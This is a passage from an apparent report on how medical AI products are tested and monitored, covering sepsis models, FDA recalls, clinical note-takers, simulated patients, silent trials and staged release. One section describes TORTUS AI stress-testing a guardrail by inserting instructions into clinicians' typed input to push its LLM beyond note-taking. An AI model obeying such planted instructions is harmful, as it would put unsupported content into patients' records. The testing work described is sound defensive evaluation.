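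### Use outside the intended purpose

A manufacturer has to state what its product is for, and regulators use this intended purpose to decide how much evidence the product needs. Products can exceed it without anyone planning it. For example, an LLM meant only to document a consultation may add a diagnosis. MHRA reports possible out-of-scope content in about 39% of the real notes TORTUS produced without active guardrails.

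Combining features can also give a product a new use. The company Numan brought a conversational weight-management product to an Airlock workshop. Participants regarded general advice on diet and exercise as wellness support, but they were more inclined to see the product as a medical device when it combined test results reviewed by a clinician, a long-term memory of the user and advice tailored to a condition. A developer who tests each feature separately could miss a risk that arises only from the combination.

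A sandbox can reproduce both problems if testers use the whole product as patients and clinicians would. Testers would notice a rate of 39% within a few dozen realistic notes if they checked them for out-of-scope content.

### Updates to another company's model

Airlock participants told the MHRA that when a product relies on another company's LLM, changes in its behaviour can be hard to trace to a particular update. They described a difficulty in managing their products, not a measured case of harm.

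The NHS team prepared for this with a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes a developer expects to make and the tests each one has to pass. The plan for its summarisation tool covers replacing the underlying LLM. A replacement counts as major or minor depending partly on whether the new model is from the same family as the old one and reasons in the same way. If the new version misses a threshold, for example on hallucinations or completeness, the change cannot go ahead under the plan.

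Sandbox testing suits this problem well, as long as the supplier announces updates and keeps the old version available until the developer has finished testing. But after each update, as after a repair, the developer has to restart the count of clean cases unless they have good reason to think the old results still apply. The same is true when developers update their own models. Commercial mammography products are updated regularly, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026).

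### Output that returns as data

A product can also change the data that people later use to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert from the sepsis model could prompt a doctor to do both, making the patient more likely to meet the definition of sepsis. The alert would then look correct even if the patient had no infection.

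The opposite error can also occur. If an alert leads to early treatment that prevents organ damage, the patient may never meet the definition, and the useful alert then counts as a false alarm.

Wong and colleagues acknowledged that feedback might have inflated their results, but had two reasons to think the effect was small. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the four health systems adopted the new model, and all four had already been using alerts from the previous version.

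Feedback also affects synthetic data, because a generator fitted to these hospitals' records would model antibiotics prompted by an alert as part of the normal course of the disease. Developers could simulate how doctors respond to alerts, but they would need evidence of how strongly alerts influence doctors.

### Which failures a sandbox could have reproduced

| Source of failure | Evidence | Could a sandbox reproduce it? | Would designers think of it? | Rare or untested? |
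|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner or image processing | Mammography AI flagged 11–12% of women | Yes, with images from the new equipment | A new scanner, yes; a barely visible upgrade, perhaps not | Untested and common |
| New diagnosis codes | Models performed worse from 2020 | Only in general form before the codes existed | Unfamiliar codes, yes; the pandemic's effects, no | Arose after release; common |
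| Local software and timing | No reliable sepsis warning in 10–30% of cases | Yes, with local systems and realistic delays | Yes, but not how often it would happen at each hospital | Common |
| Declining scrutiny | Expert opinion; no measured decline | The worst case, yes; the actual decline, hardly | Yes | Arises after release; lets rare errors through |
| Use outside the intended purpose | Possible out-of-scope content in 39% of one product's notes | Yes, with realistic use of the whole product | Some uses | Untested and common |
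| Update to a third-party model | Developers' concerns; no measured harm | Yes, once the new version exists | Yes | Arises after release; could be rare or common |
| Feedback into later data | Possible inflation of a sepsis model's accuracy | Only with a model of how clinicians respond | Yes, the problem is well known | Arises after release; size unknown |

Step 3 is right about what sandboxes usually leave out, but a sandbox could include much of it. The main obstacle is missing information. Before release, nobody has next year's diagnosis codes or knows how closely staff will read the thousandth summary, and the speed of blood tests varies by hospital. Most of the failures that researchers have measured affected at least several cases in every hundred, so a small test under the right conditions would have found them.

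### The Epic sepsis model

The first version of Epic's sepsis model does not fit easily into the argument about rare failures, because it failed often. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019 and published the results in 2021.

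Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalisations. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. It identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the AUROC as 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

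A far smaller test, of about 1,500 hospitalisations, would have been enough. That is less than two weeks' worth at Michigan and would include around 100 patients with sepsis. If the model missed 67 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share missed would run from 57% to 75%. The University of Melbourne's *Deployed worldwide. Validated nowhere* argues that a silent trial, which runs a product on live data without showing clinicians the output, would have exposed the problem before the model reached patients.

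But real records alone would not have been enough, because Epic's own figures also came from real patients at three sites. The two evaluations defined sepsis differently. Singh explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and only the cases they did recognise. It also used antibiotics as a predictor, so a high score could reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis.

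A synthetic test set could easily have hidden this fault. A generator fitted to Epic's development records would have reproduced the same billing codes and onset times, and making it more faithful to those records would not have helped. To expose the fault, a tester needed a separate definition of sepsis and had to exclude predictions made after doctors had acted.

Dutta and colleagues show how much these choices still matter. They ran the second version on 198,494 hospital encounters without showing anyone the scores. Its AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. The 0.89 fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a usual step when doctors suspect sepsis.

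Michigan's result was not an outlier. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies of the first version and found an AUROC of 0.65. Individual results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and with more patients who had cancer or several illnesses. A good result at one hospital was therefore weak evidence that the model would work well at another.

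Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a different type of model and that hospitals can adjust to their own records. Wong and colleagues compared both versions on 227,091 encounters. Across the four health systems, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the original.

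The new version also needs local testing. To detect 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of cases. Even with the right threshold, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The Epic case strongly supports testing on local records with a sound definition of the disease, but it is weak evidence that synthetic tests miss rare failures.

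### What product recalls show

Recalls give a broader view of what goes wrong after release. In the United States, a recall can mean correcting a product, for example with a software fix, or removing it from the market. Most AI devices there reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one but does not always require prospective testing on people.

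In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, and delayed or lost function for 44. Seventy-nine recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate previously reported for all 510(k) devices. A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency was "not able to confirm" the figures.

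In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices on a similar list. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days.

A rare fault can lead to an early recall if the product is widely used. At 10,000 uses a day, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses will probably appear within the first few days. An early recall therefore does not show that the fault was common enough for a modest test to have found it. To tell rare faults from common ones, researchers would need to know how many times people used each device before someone noticed the problem, and recall counts do not provide this.

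The studies also seem to disagree about how often problems arise from the way people use a device. Ren and colleagues searched incident reports and manufacturers' safety notices for each device, and found usage problems for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, software problems for 11 and output problems for 10. They write that use-related problems most often triggered recalls, but a usage problem reported for a device is not necessarily the reason for its recall. Popular devices may also attract more reports of every kind.

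In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) looked at the official root causes of 162 recalls. Only two were use errors, while 68 were faults in software design and 37 were still under investigation. Manufacturers largely determine these causes themselves, and the same event can fit more than one category. If doctors repeatedly misread a confusing screen, for example, the hospital may report a usage problem and the manufacturer may record a design fault. The true share of recalls that depend on use could therefore be well above 1%, but we cannot tell from these studies, which also leave out incidents that nobody reported.

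The evidence on clinical validation is more consistent, though still observational. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for company type, clearance year and medical specialty. Ren and colleagues found that 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study had been recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one.

Part of that threefold difference may come from the kinds of device. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone software. After accounting for such features, Ren and colleagues estimated the one-year recall risk of a typical device with no reported problems at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely.

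Lee and colleagues counted tests on existing patient data as validation, along with prospective trials, so their result supports testing on real records, as the Epic case does. None of the three recall studies compared devices tested on synthetic data with other devices. Of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025, researchers had tested only three for their effect on patient outcomes, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026).

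## Products tested both in simulation and in real use

Testing one product both in simulation and in real use is a more direct way than counting recalls to find out what synthetic tests miss. TORTUS AI did this with its note-taking software in the second phase of the AI Airlock.

### How TORTUS AI ran the comparison

TORTUS AI wanted to know how well two safeguards keep unsupported statements out of its notes. The Shell, a filter, checks a draft note against the transcript and removes or rewrites unsupported statements. The Context Guardrail screens the extra information clinicians can type in for the note, and is meant to block instructions that would make the LLM do more than take notes.

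In the simulated part of the test, the company used the acted and expert-written consultations described earlier. It always inserted text into the box, choosing texts that had already changed the product's behaviour in internal tests. Some were requests for content outside the product's purpose, and others looked like ordinary clinical remarks. The live part was a form of silent trial, in which the company ran real consultations, along with anything the clinicians had typed, through a parallel copy of the product. It tried every combination of the two safeguards on each consultation. The estimates in MHRA's case study report are based on 100 simulated consultations and up to 1,745 live ones.

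Software split each note into short chunks and checked whether the transcript or the typed text supported each one. A note's precision is the share of its chunks that were supported. An LLM, GPT-5.2, then flagged every note with at least one unsupported chunk that it judged could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. For example, it flagged a note that said the patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, which the transcript did not support, because a doctor who believed the statement might not consider an asbestos-related disease.

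| Safeguards on | Unsupported text, simulated | Unsupported text, live | Notes flagged, simulated | Notes flagged, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.1% | 3.0% | 56% | 39% |
| Guardrail only | 1.6% | 2.9% | 42% | 30% |
| Filter only | 0.3% | 1.0% | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 0.2% | 1.1% | 10% | 20% |

The 30% in the last column may be a misprint. TORTUS AI reports a standard deviation of 0.49 for that figure, which fits a rate of about 40%, so the guardrail may have made no difference there.

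### The filter worked in both settings, the guardrail in one

Simulation correctly predicted that the filter would help. On its own, the filter removed 86% of the unsupported text in simulation and 67% in live use. But simulation underestimated how much unsupported text would remain. With both safeguards on, precision was 0.998 in simulation and 0.989 in live use, which means the unsupported share was about five times higher in live use (rounding in the published figures allows anything from four to eight times).

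Without the safeguards, the share of unsupported statements was only 1.4 times higher in live use than in simulation. A developer who measured that gap and assumed it also applied with the safeguards on would have badly underestimated the remaining errors. One possible reason is that the filter recognises unsupported statements more easily in tidy simulated consultations than in real ones.

On flagged notes, the unprotected product did worse in simulation than in live use (56% in simulation, 39% live), probably because of the inserted text. The protected product did better in simulation than in live use (10% in simulation, 20% live).

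Live notes also varied far more than simulated ones. In TORTUS AI's statistical model, the variance in precision between consultations was 3.68 in live use and 1.39 in simulation, on a logarithmic scale. So in a live consultation one standard deviation worse than average, the odds that a chunk was unsupported were nearly seven times the average, compared with about three times in simulation. Risky text was also more concentrated in live notes. Before the safeguards, an average of 2.9% of the chunks in a live note could have affected a decision, but only 39% of the notes contained any such chunks, and in those notes the average share was about 7%. The same calculation for the simulated notes gives 4%. A doctor who has seen several good notes may therefore still meet a much worse one.

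The guardrail clearly helped in simulation but had no significant effect in live use. TORTUS AI attributes this to real users rarely typing the kind of instructions it inserted in simulation. Only about 15% of consultations in the live sample had any typed text, so the guardrail had nothing to screen in the rest. The company also analysed 87 live consultations with typed text. With the filter off, the guardrail's estimated effect on risky content in these consultations was about a sixth of its effect in simulation, and could have been zero.

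In live use, notes had higher precision when the clinician had typed in additional information, perhaps because the LLM had more facts to draw on and the checker had more to compare the note with. The simulation could not have shown this difference, because every simulated consultation included typed text.

### What the comparison leaves open

Simulation and live use differed in several ways at once, so nobody can tell how much each difference contributed to the gap. One difference was the inserted text. The mix of patients also differed. Infections dominated the simulated consultations, while cardiovascular conditions were the most common category in live use, followed by mental health. Live users could also choose from hundreds of note templates, many of which they or their service had customised. Real recordings may include background noise, interruptions and a child and parent talking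 over each other. To separate the effects of these differences, TORTUS AI would have to change one at a time, for example by rerunning the live consultations with a single template.

Even the live figures don't include some errors. The checker compares the note with the transcript, not the recording, so if the speech software mishears 15 mg as 50 mg, a note that says 50 mg counts as supported. Noisy recordings probably make such mistakes more common in real use, so the true gap between the settings could be wider than measured. Precision also doesn't measure omissions. The filter and the scoring look for support in the same sources, so if both miss a type of unsupported statement, the filter will seem better than it is.

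In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial note-takers on the same 142 consultations, a mixture of recorded encounters and written scenarios. They verified at least one failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. The figure fell to 24.8% when they excluded invented identities and dates, which a connection to the patient's record would have prevented. They warn that any such rate depends partly on the instrument used to measure it. Comparing their 31.3% with TORTUS's 20% therefore does not show which products fail less often.

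Fox and colleagues also found a failure that published lists of note-taking errors did not include. A clinician mentioned a treatment and then explicitly took it back, but the note recorded it as care the patient had received. Two products made this mistake, both in the same consultation. Without that consultation in the test, the failure would have stayed unknown, and an average error rate would barely have changed.

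TORTUS AI measured averages of this sort, not rare harms. A dangerous error that occurs in 1 note in 10,000 would have had an 84% chance of never appearing in the 1,745 live consultations. The company also measured drafts before clinicians could correct them. The comparison is good evidence that simulation can misjudge common errors by a large factor. It is only indirect evidence about rare ones, although greater variation between notes leaves more room for extreme cases.

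### The warning about conditions that seldom occur

The Airlock has a committee of experts from the health service, academia and the bodies that assess medical devices. In MHRA's programme report, the committee warns that manufacturers may treat synthetic or adversarial testing as sufficient evidence of real-world performance, and may then optimise a product for conditions that rarely arise and miss the variation that occurs in practice. The warning fits TORTUS, whose simulated consultations contained far more improper instructions and far less variety than real ones.

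MHRA's broader finding is that controlled testing does not sufficiently replicate performance in use, but its measurements support a narrower claim. Four of the seven products in the second phase went through workshops only, and TORTUS is the example the agency describes in detail. MHRA's practical advice does not depend on how general the finding is. The agency suggests that manufacturers identify, before release, which assumptions about users, data and clinical setting may not hold, and decide how they will monitor each one. TORTUS AI could have listed "every consultation includes typed text" as one of these assumptions before running any tests.

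TORTUS AI defends the guardrail as protection against an unlikely event that could have serious consequences, and the committee's warning does not mean that the company should remove it. A live test of a few hundred consultations could hardly have shown such a benefit. Suppose that 1 consultation in 1,000 contained an instruction like those in the simulation. With the filter on, the guardrail cut the share of flagged simulated notes from 13% to 10%, or by 3 notes in 100. At that rate, it would prevent about 3 flagged notes in 100,000 live consultations.

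As in importance sampling, TORTUS AI tested a rare condition heavily, which is a sensible way to check whether the guardrail works when someone misuses the box. But the 3 in 100 figure does not measure the benefit to ordinary users. To calculate that, the company needs live data on how often clinicians type improper instructions. It would also have to show that the guardrail stops instructions worded differently from the ones it tested.

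### NHS England's synthetic hospital records

The NHS tool Safe Summarisation went through the Airlock using only synthetic records. It condenses the notes from a hospital stay into a draft that clinicians can use for discharge letters, handovers and coding. NHS England's team generated a sequence of events for each imaginary patient, then had an LLM write the clinical notes for each event from a template.

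Clinicians reviewed the notes in two rounds and then attended a workshop. They found that some types of note were missing, the text was too long and some abbreviations were unrealistic. They also objected that the notes did not record whether doctors had ruled out warning symptoms, and that some reasons for admission were too vague, such as sepsis without an identified cause. In response, the team changed the generator so that it identifies the relevant warning symptoms and makes sure the notes record that doctors ruled them out.

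These changes made the records more convincing but may also have made them tidier than real ones. Doctors sometimes forget to document a warning symptom, and some patients have sepsis of unknown cause. A summariser might wrongly fill such a gap, for instance by stating that a symptom was absent when nobody had checked. The test cannot catch this error if the generator always supplies the missing information.

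TORTUS AI had a similar problem when it considered adding synthetic consultations to its test. It wrote a 16-question checklist to judge their realism, consistency, medical accuracy and empathy, and had an LLM apply it. MedSynth, a wholly synthetic dataset, scored 90%, while the acted and expert-written sets scored 82% to 87%. Yet only 10% of the MedSynth conversations contained hesitations, interruptions or unfinished sentences, compared with 100% in the other sets. This difference is the one most likely to matter to software that listens to people talk, but it was not visible in the overall score. The company concluded that it should rethink the checklist, and did not use synthetic consultations in the comparison.

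NHS England used its records mainly to find out whether automated scores would reflect changes in the tool's performance, and some did. When the team replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the summaries became more complete and more concise, but their readability score unexpectedly fell. The newer model seemed to pack more information into each section.

The team was less successful with an imaginary new disease. When it introduced the disease halfway through a four-week period, none of the scores changed. The LLM that wrote the summaries could infer enough from the surrounding text to handle the unfamiliar name, which is reassuring. But the disease was also unfamiliar to the LLM that judged the summaries, so it might have missed a mistake. The completeness score fell only after the team deleted the symptoms and other details from the affected patients' notes, which means the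 test was detecting missing information rather than a new disease.

When the team summarised and scored the same notes 500 times, completeness varied widely from run to run, but groundedness, the share of sentences that the source notes support, stayed at 100%. The team had not calibrated the judge against clinicians, and it did not assess how severe the errors were or whether they affected some groups more than others.

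NHS England acknowledges that its evidence included no real patient notes, no clinicians under time pressure and no comparison between hospitals. It describes the approach as plausible but not proven in live conditions. The TORTUS results are a reason to take that caveat seriously, because a fivefold difference in unsupported text was not visible in the product's near-perfect simulation score. Safe Summarisation has no live results, so its gap between simulation and real use could be larger or smaller.

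### Simulated patients and 1,298 people

A product that talks to patients depends on what they tell it and what they do with its answer. Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues measured both in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, published in *Nature Medicine*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*. The team recruited 1,298 people online and asked each to work out what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search.

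The team also gave the scenarios directly to the LLMs, and separately had another LLM play the patient. It told the simulated patients to use lay language, keep their messages short, and neither apply medical knowledge nor invent symptoms. VentureBeat reports how often each arrangement identified a relevant condition:

| Who worked on the scenario | Relevant condition identified |
|---|---|
| LLM alone | 94.9% |
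| Simulated patient with an LLM | 60.7% |
| Person with an LLM | At most 34.5% |
| Person without an LLM | 47.0% |

Tests with simulated patients predicted the results of real use much better than tests of the LLMs' medical knowledge alone. The score fell from 94.9% on medical knowledge to 60.7% with simulated patients, which is more than half of the drop to 34.5% with real users. But the simulation would still have led a developer to the wrong decision. The chatbots would have appeared to help, since people without an LLM scored 47.0%, when in real use people did worse with them than without.

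In the conversations, participants left out details that mattered. One participant with a gallstone scenario described severe stomach pain after a takeaway but didn't say where the pain was, and Command R+ suggested indigestion. Participants also failed to pick out the right answer when they received it. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, roughly twice the share of participants who gave one as their final answer. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that the LLMs often mixed good and bad suggestions, which users found hard to tell apart.

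A simulated patient is likely to make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Even when an LLM is told not to use medical knowledge, its prompt contains the whole scenario and it processes every reply in full. A person may skim the reply or remember only its last suggestion.

The three LLMs are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a GP who co-wrote the study says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. The 94.9% also shows that more medical knowledge could not have closed most of the gap. According to The Decoder, the team expects that a medical LLM for the public would have to manage the conversation and ask for information itself, because users do not know what is relevant.

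The participants in this controlled study were not ill, they followed a script, and nobody's care depended on the result. A developer could run the same test before release, so it counts as sandbox validation. This weakens the critics' third step, because a sandbox that includes people does not have to hold human behaviour fixed. About 50 people using a chatbot, rather than the study's 1,298 participants, would have been enough to show that the true figure was well below 60.7%. The failure was not rare, but it had not been tested for in simulation.

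People acting out a scenario may still behave differently from people in pain, who might describe their symptoms less clearly or pay more attention to the answer. It is unclear from the Oxford results which effect is stronger.

### Why simulated users are too easy

Outside medicine, researchers have compared simulated and real users in more detail. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 451 people to use an AI agent for 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. They then had 31 LLMs play the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

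Like the simulated users in Mittal and colleagues' chatbot tests, the simulated customers were too cooperative and more alike than the people. They tended to give all their information at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and, when the agent made a mistake, quietly tried something else instead of objecting. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

Zhou and colleagues scored how closely the simulated customers resembled people on a 100-point scale that combined behaviour, success rates and feedback. The best LLM scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable LLMs were not reliably better at playing the customer, so developers cannot assume that the next model will close this gap.

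Simulated customers matched real ones more closely on success rates alone. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success with simulated and real customers in each group. Among the LLMs they highlight, the smallest average difference was 9.6 percentage points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points between different groups of people. A simulated user can therefore estimate reasonably well how often an agent succeeds but still misrepresent how people react when it fails. With a health chatbot, whether a bad answer causes harm may depend on how the person reacts to it.

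### A diagnostic chatbot with real patients

Performance does not always drop sharply when real patients replace simulated ones. Google's AMIE is a chatbot that interviews patients and suggests possible diagnoses. In earlier studies with trained patient actors, it matched or outperformed primary care doctors on several measures. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues then tested it at a Boston clinic with 100 patients who had booked an urgent appointment (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026).

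Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit, while a doctor watched on a shared screen. The doctor had to stop the conversation if the patient was at risk of harm, became very distressed because of the AI or asked to end the session. None of the conversations met these criteria. Eight weeks later, the team checked the patients' records for the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included it in 90% of cases, and its top three had included it in 75%. Evaluators who did not know the source of each plan found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's plans and the doctors', but rated the doctors' as more practical and cost-effective.

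AMIE asks the questions itself, unlike the chatbots in the Oxford study, which mostly relied on users to volunteer the important details. That may be why it did better with real patients. However, the 90% and 34.5% figures are not comparable, because Brodeur and colleagues scored AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, while the Oxford team scored the participants' own conclusions.

The size of the gap between AMIE's performance in simulation and with real patients is also unknown. Google had moved the system to a newer model and revised its instructions since the studies with actors, and the clinical study used different measures. The patients were also a selected group. Staff had already ruled out emergencies, and patients needed to have English as a main language and a device larger than a phone. The study excluded mental health complaints because the earlier simulated studies had not validated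 AMIE for them.

None of the 100 conversations had a safety stop, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. AMIE may also have made errors that did not lead to a stop. After each conversation, the supervising doctor spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes or fabricated statements, a safeguard that few clinics could provide in routine use.

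## Silent trials, staged release and post-market monitoring

Google could try AMIE on real patients because a doctor watched every conversation and could stop it. Few products will have such close supervision, so developers need other ways to learn from real use without endangering many people. One is the silent trial, which hides the product's output from those giving care. In a staged release, developers let a limited number of patients use the product first. Post-market monitoring covers everyone who uses it after release, so it can observe the most, but by then any undetected fault can already harm patients.

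### Silent trials

A product in a silent trial receives the hospital's live data, including images from new scanners, blood tests that arrive late and patients whom nobody thought to simulate. Its errors cannot harm those patients, because nobody acts on the output. The London mammography trial revealed the unsuitable threshold this way, and the team adjusted it while Google's system still had no influence on care.

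Silent trials also prevent a model's alerts from affecting the outcomes used to evaluate it. Doctors who cannot see a sepsis alert cannot respond to it, so the alert does not change which patients later meet the definition of sepsis. Comparing predictions with outcomes becomes much harder after release, when doctors can act on the alerts.

A silent trial cannot show how people would react to a product's output, such as whether a tired doctor would notice an error. Silent trials also work poorly for products whose output affects their next input. A chatbot's questions determine what the patient says next, so nobody can test one silently on a conversation that a doctor is leading.

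Automated insulin delivery has a similar problem. Suppose a new algorithm runs silently alongside the one that controls a patient's pump. Both receive the same sensor readings, so after intravenous acetaminophen the trial would record that the new algorithm called for too much insulin. But the pump never delivers that dose, so the next reading does not reflect it. The team would have to use a simulator to estimate whether the algorithm would have corrected its mistake or made it worse.

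The main drawback of a silent trial is the time it takes. A hospital with 100 suitable cases a day would need 300 days to supply the 30,000 that can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Someone also has to check the output. In the meantime, patients get no benefit from the product, which creates an ethical problem if it detects a tumour that the doctors missed. The team should decide beforehand when to tell the doctors about a finding. Telling them protects the patient but changes the outcome that the trial was meant to measure.

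### Staged release and the National Commission

A staged release exposes patients to the product's errors, but it limits the number of patients exposed. The UK may soon build this into its approval process. In September 2025, MHRA set up an independent advisory body, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. One is for MHRA to introduce staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Hospitals would use a new model under close supervision and tight restrictions until evidence from real use justified fuller authorisation. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, developers could start with healthcare providers that can show they are ready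 for AI, and would collect evidence there towards full authorisation.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The law firm Burges Salmon explains in *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) that MHRA has committed only to exploring staged authorisation, and that the response does not immediately change the law. A detailed implementation plan is due by spring 2027. The Portuguese-language article *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026) reports that the government expects to have a preliminary version by the end of 2026.

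Suppose a first stage includes 3,000 patients, each of whom uses the product once, and staff find no failures. By the rule of three, we can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. A product that fails once in 10,000 uses would have a 74% chance of completing this stage without a failure. The limit of 1 in 1,000 assumes that staff recognise every failure. If they recognise only one in five, the failure rate could be as high as 1 in 200.

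A first stage without failures also limits the likely harm in the next one. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, another 3,000 patients would experience three failures on average. If none occur, the limit falls to 1 in 2,000, so the next 6,000 patients would again experience at most three on average. A developer who went straight from 3,000 patients to 30,000 would risk 27 failures among the additional 27,000. Doubling the total number of patients at each stage is slower but keeps the expected number of failures per stage to three at most.

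Recognizing failures quickly matters even more than the size of the stages. If staff spot the first failure and the developer suspends the product, most of the later failures never happen. The developer will count any failures that staff miss as successes and expand the release based on a false record.

The first stage may also be easier than the later ones. Hospitals that can demonstrate readiness for AI probably have better records and more technical support than average, and their staff know that the product is on trial. Epic's sepsis model performed very differently from one hospital to another, so 3,000 uses without a failure at three well-prepared hospitals would be weak evidence about a fourth with older systems. Developers can reduce this problem by adding some ordinary hospitals before they expand the release widely.

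### Incident reports

After release, the simplest form of monitoring is to wait for people to report problems. In the UK, patients and clinicians can use MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, while manufacturers use a separate online system, MORE. MHRA's report on the Airlock pilot says that end users and manufacturers do not use these systems enough. One reason is that many clinicians do not know Yellow Card covers AI devices, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, which summarises the 761 responses to the Commission's call for evidence.

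The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that a product fails harmfully once in 10,000 uses, that someone recognises one failure in five, and that people report one in ten of the failures they recognise. The rate of reports per use is then

1/10,000 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 1/500,000

The product needs about 1.5 million uses (three times 500,000) for a 95% chance that anyone reports a failure. By then it will have failed about 150 times.

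One report may not prompt action, because a single odd result could have many explanations. If an investigator needs three similar reports before suspecting the product, it would have to be used about 3.2 million times, and fail about 315 times, for a 95% chance of receiving them. Even then, the reports, like recall counts, don't reveal the failure rate, because three reports could represent three failures or several hundred.

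Reports still have an advantage over every automatic method, because a person can notice something nobody planned to measure. Dexcom's problem with hydroxyurea was found this way, partly because the patient took the drug continuously and could see the error repeatedly. But a patient harmed by a single wrong sentence in a discharge letter may never connect the harm to the software.

### Tracking inputs, outputs and users with FAMOS

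Hospitals can also look for signs of trouble before anyone reports an incident. FAMOS, a dashboard from the company Newton's Tree, does this by tracking three measures in real time, according to the MHRA. FAMOS was part of the Airlock pilot.

The first measure is the quality of the data entering the AI product. FAMOS looks for unusual inputs and for gradual changes, such as those a new scanner might cause. The second is the AI's output. If a product that normally finds a suspected abnormality in 10% of X-rays starts finding one in 15%, the patients, the equipment or the product may have changed. Such changes are called drift when they alter the product's performance. The third is how often staff agree with the AI. Very high agreement may be a sign of automation bias, accepting a computer's answer without properly checking it.

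A hospital can calculate these measures almost immediately because none of them requires a confirmed diagnosis. But without that diagnosis, the hospital cannot use them to determine directly whether the AI was right.

Newton's Tree tested FAMOS with chest X-ray products from Qure.ai and Annalise at Leeds Teaching Hospitals and at NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde. The test used existing X-rays rather than those of patients waiting for results. The company expected to include close to 3,000 patients. The MHRA's account gives interim findings, with 180 reports reviewed across the two sites.

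The dashboard displayed the data with little delay. Most of the unusual inputs had ordinary explanations, such as jewellery, the patient's position or a side view instead of a front view. Glasgow's X-rays contained twice as many artefacts (unwanted marks or objects in the image) as those from Leeds. The Glasgow images also formed four distinct clusters, probably because they came from four hospitals. A developer who treated Glasgow as a single site could have missed this variation. Nobody has yet confirmed its cause or shown that it affects the AI's accuracy.

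Agreement between the X-ray readers and the AI rose over time in Glasgow but stayed fairly stable in Leeds. Readers in Glasgow also reported more positive findings over time, a trend that differed significantly from the one in Leeds. All four Glasgow readers were trainees, and some of their sessions took place at night or early in the morning. Leeds had three radiographers with more than ten years' experience each and one trainee, all working office hours.

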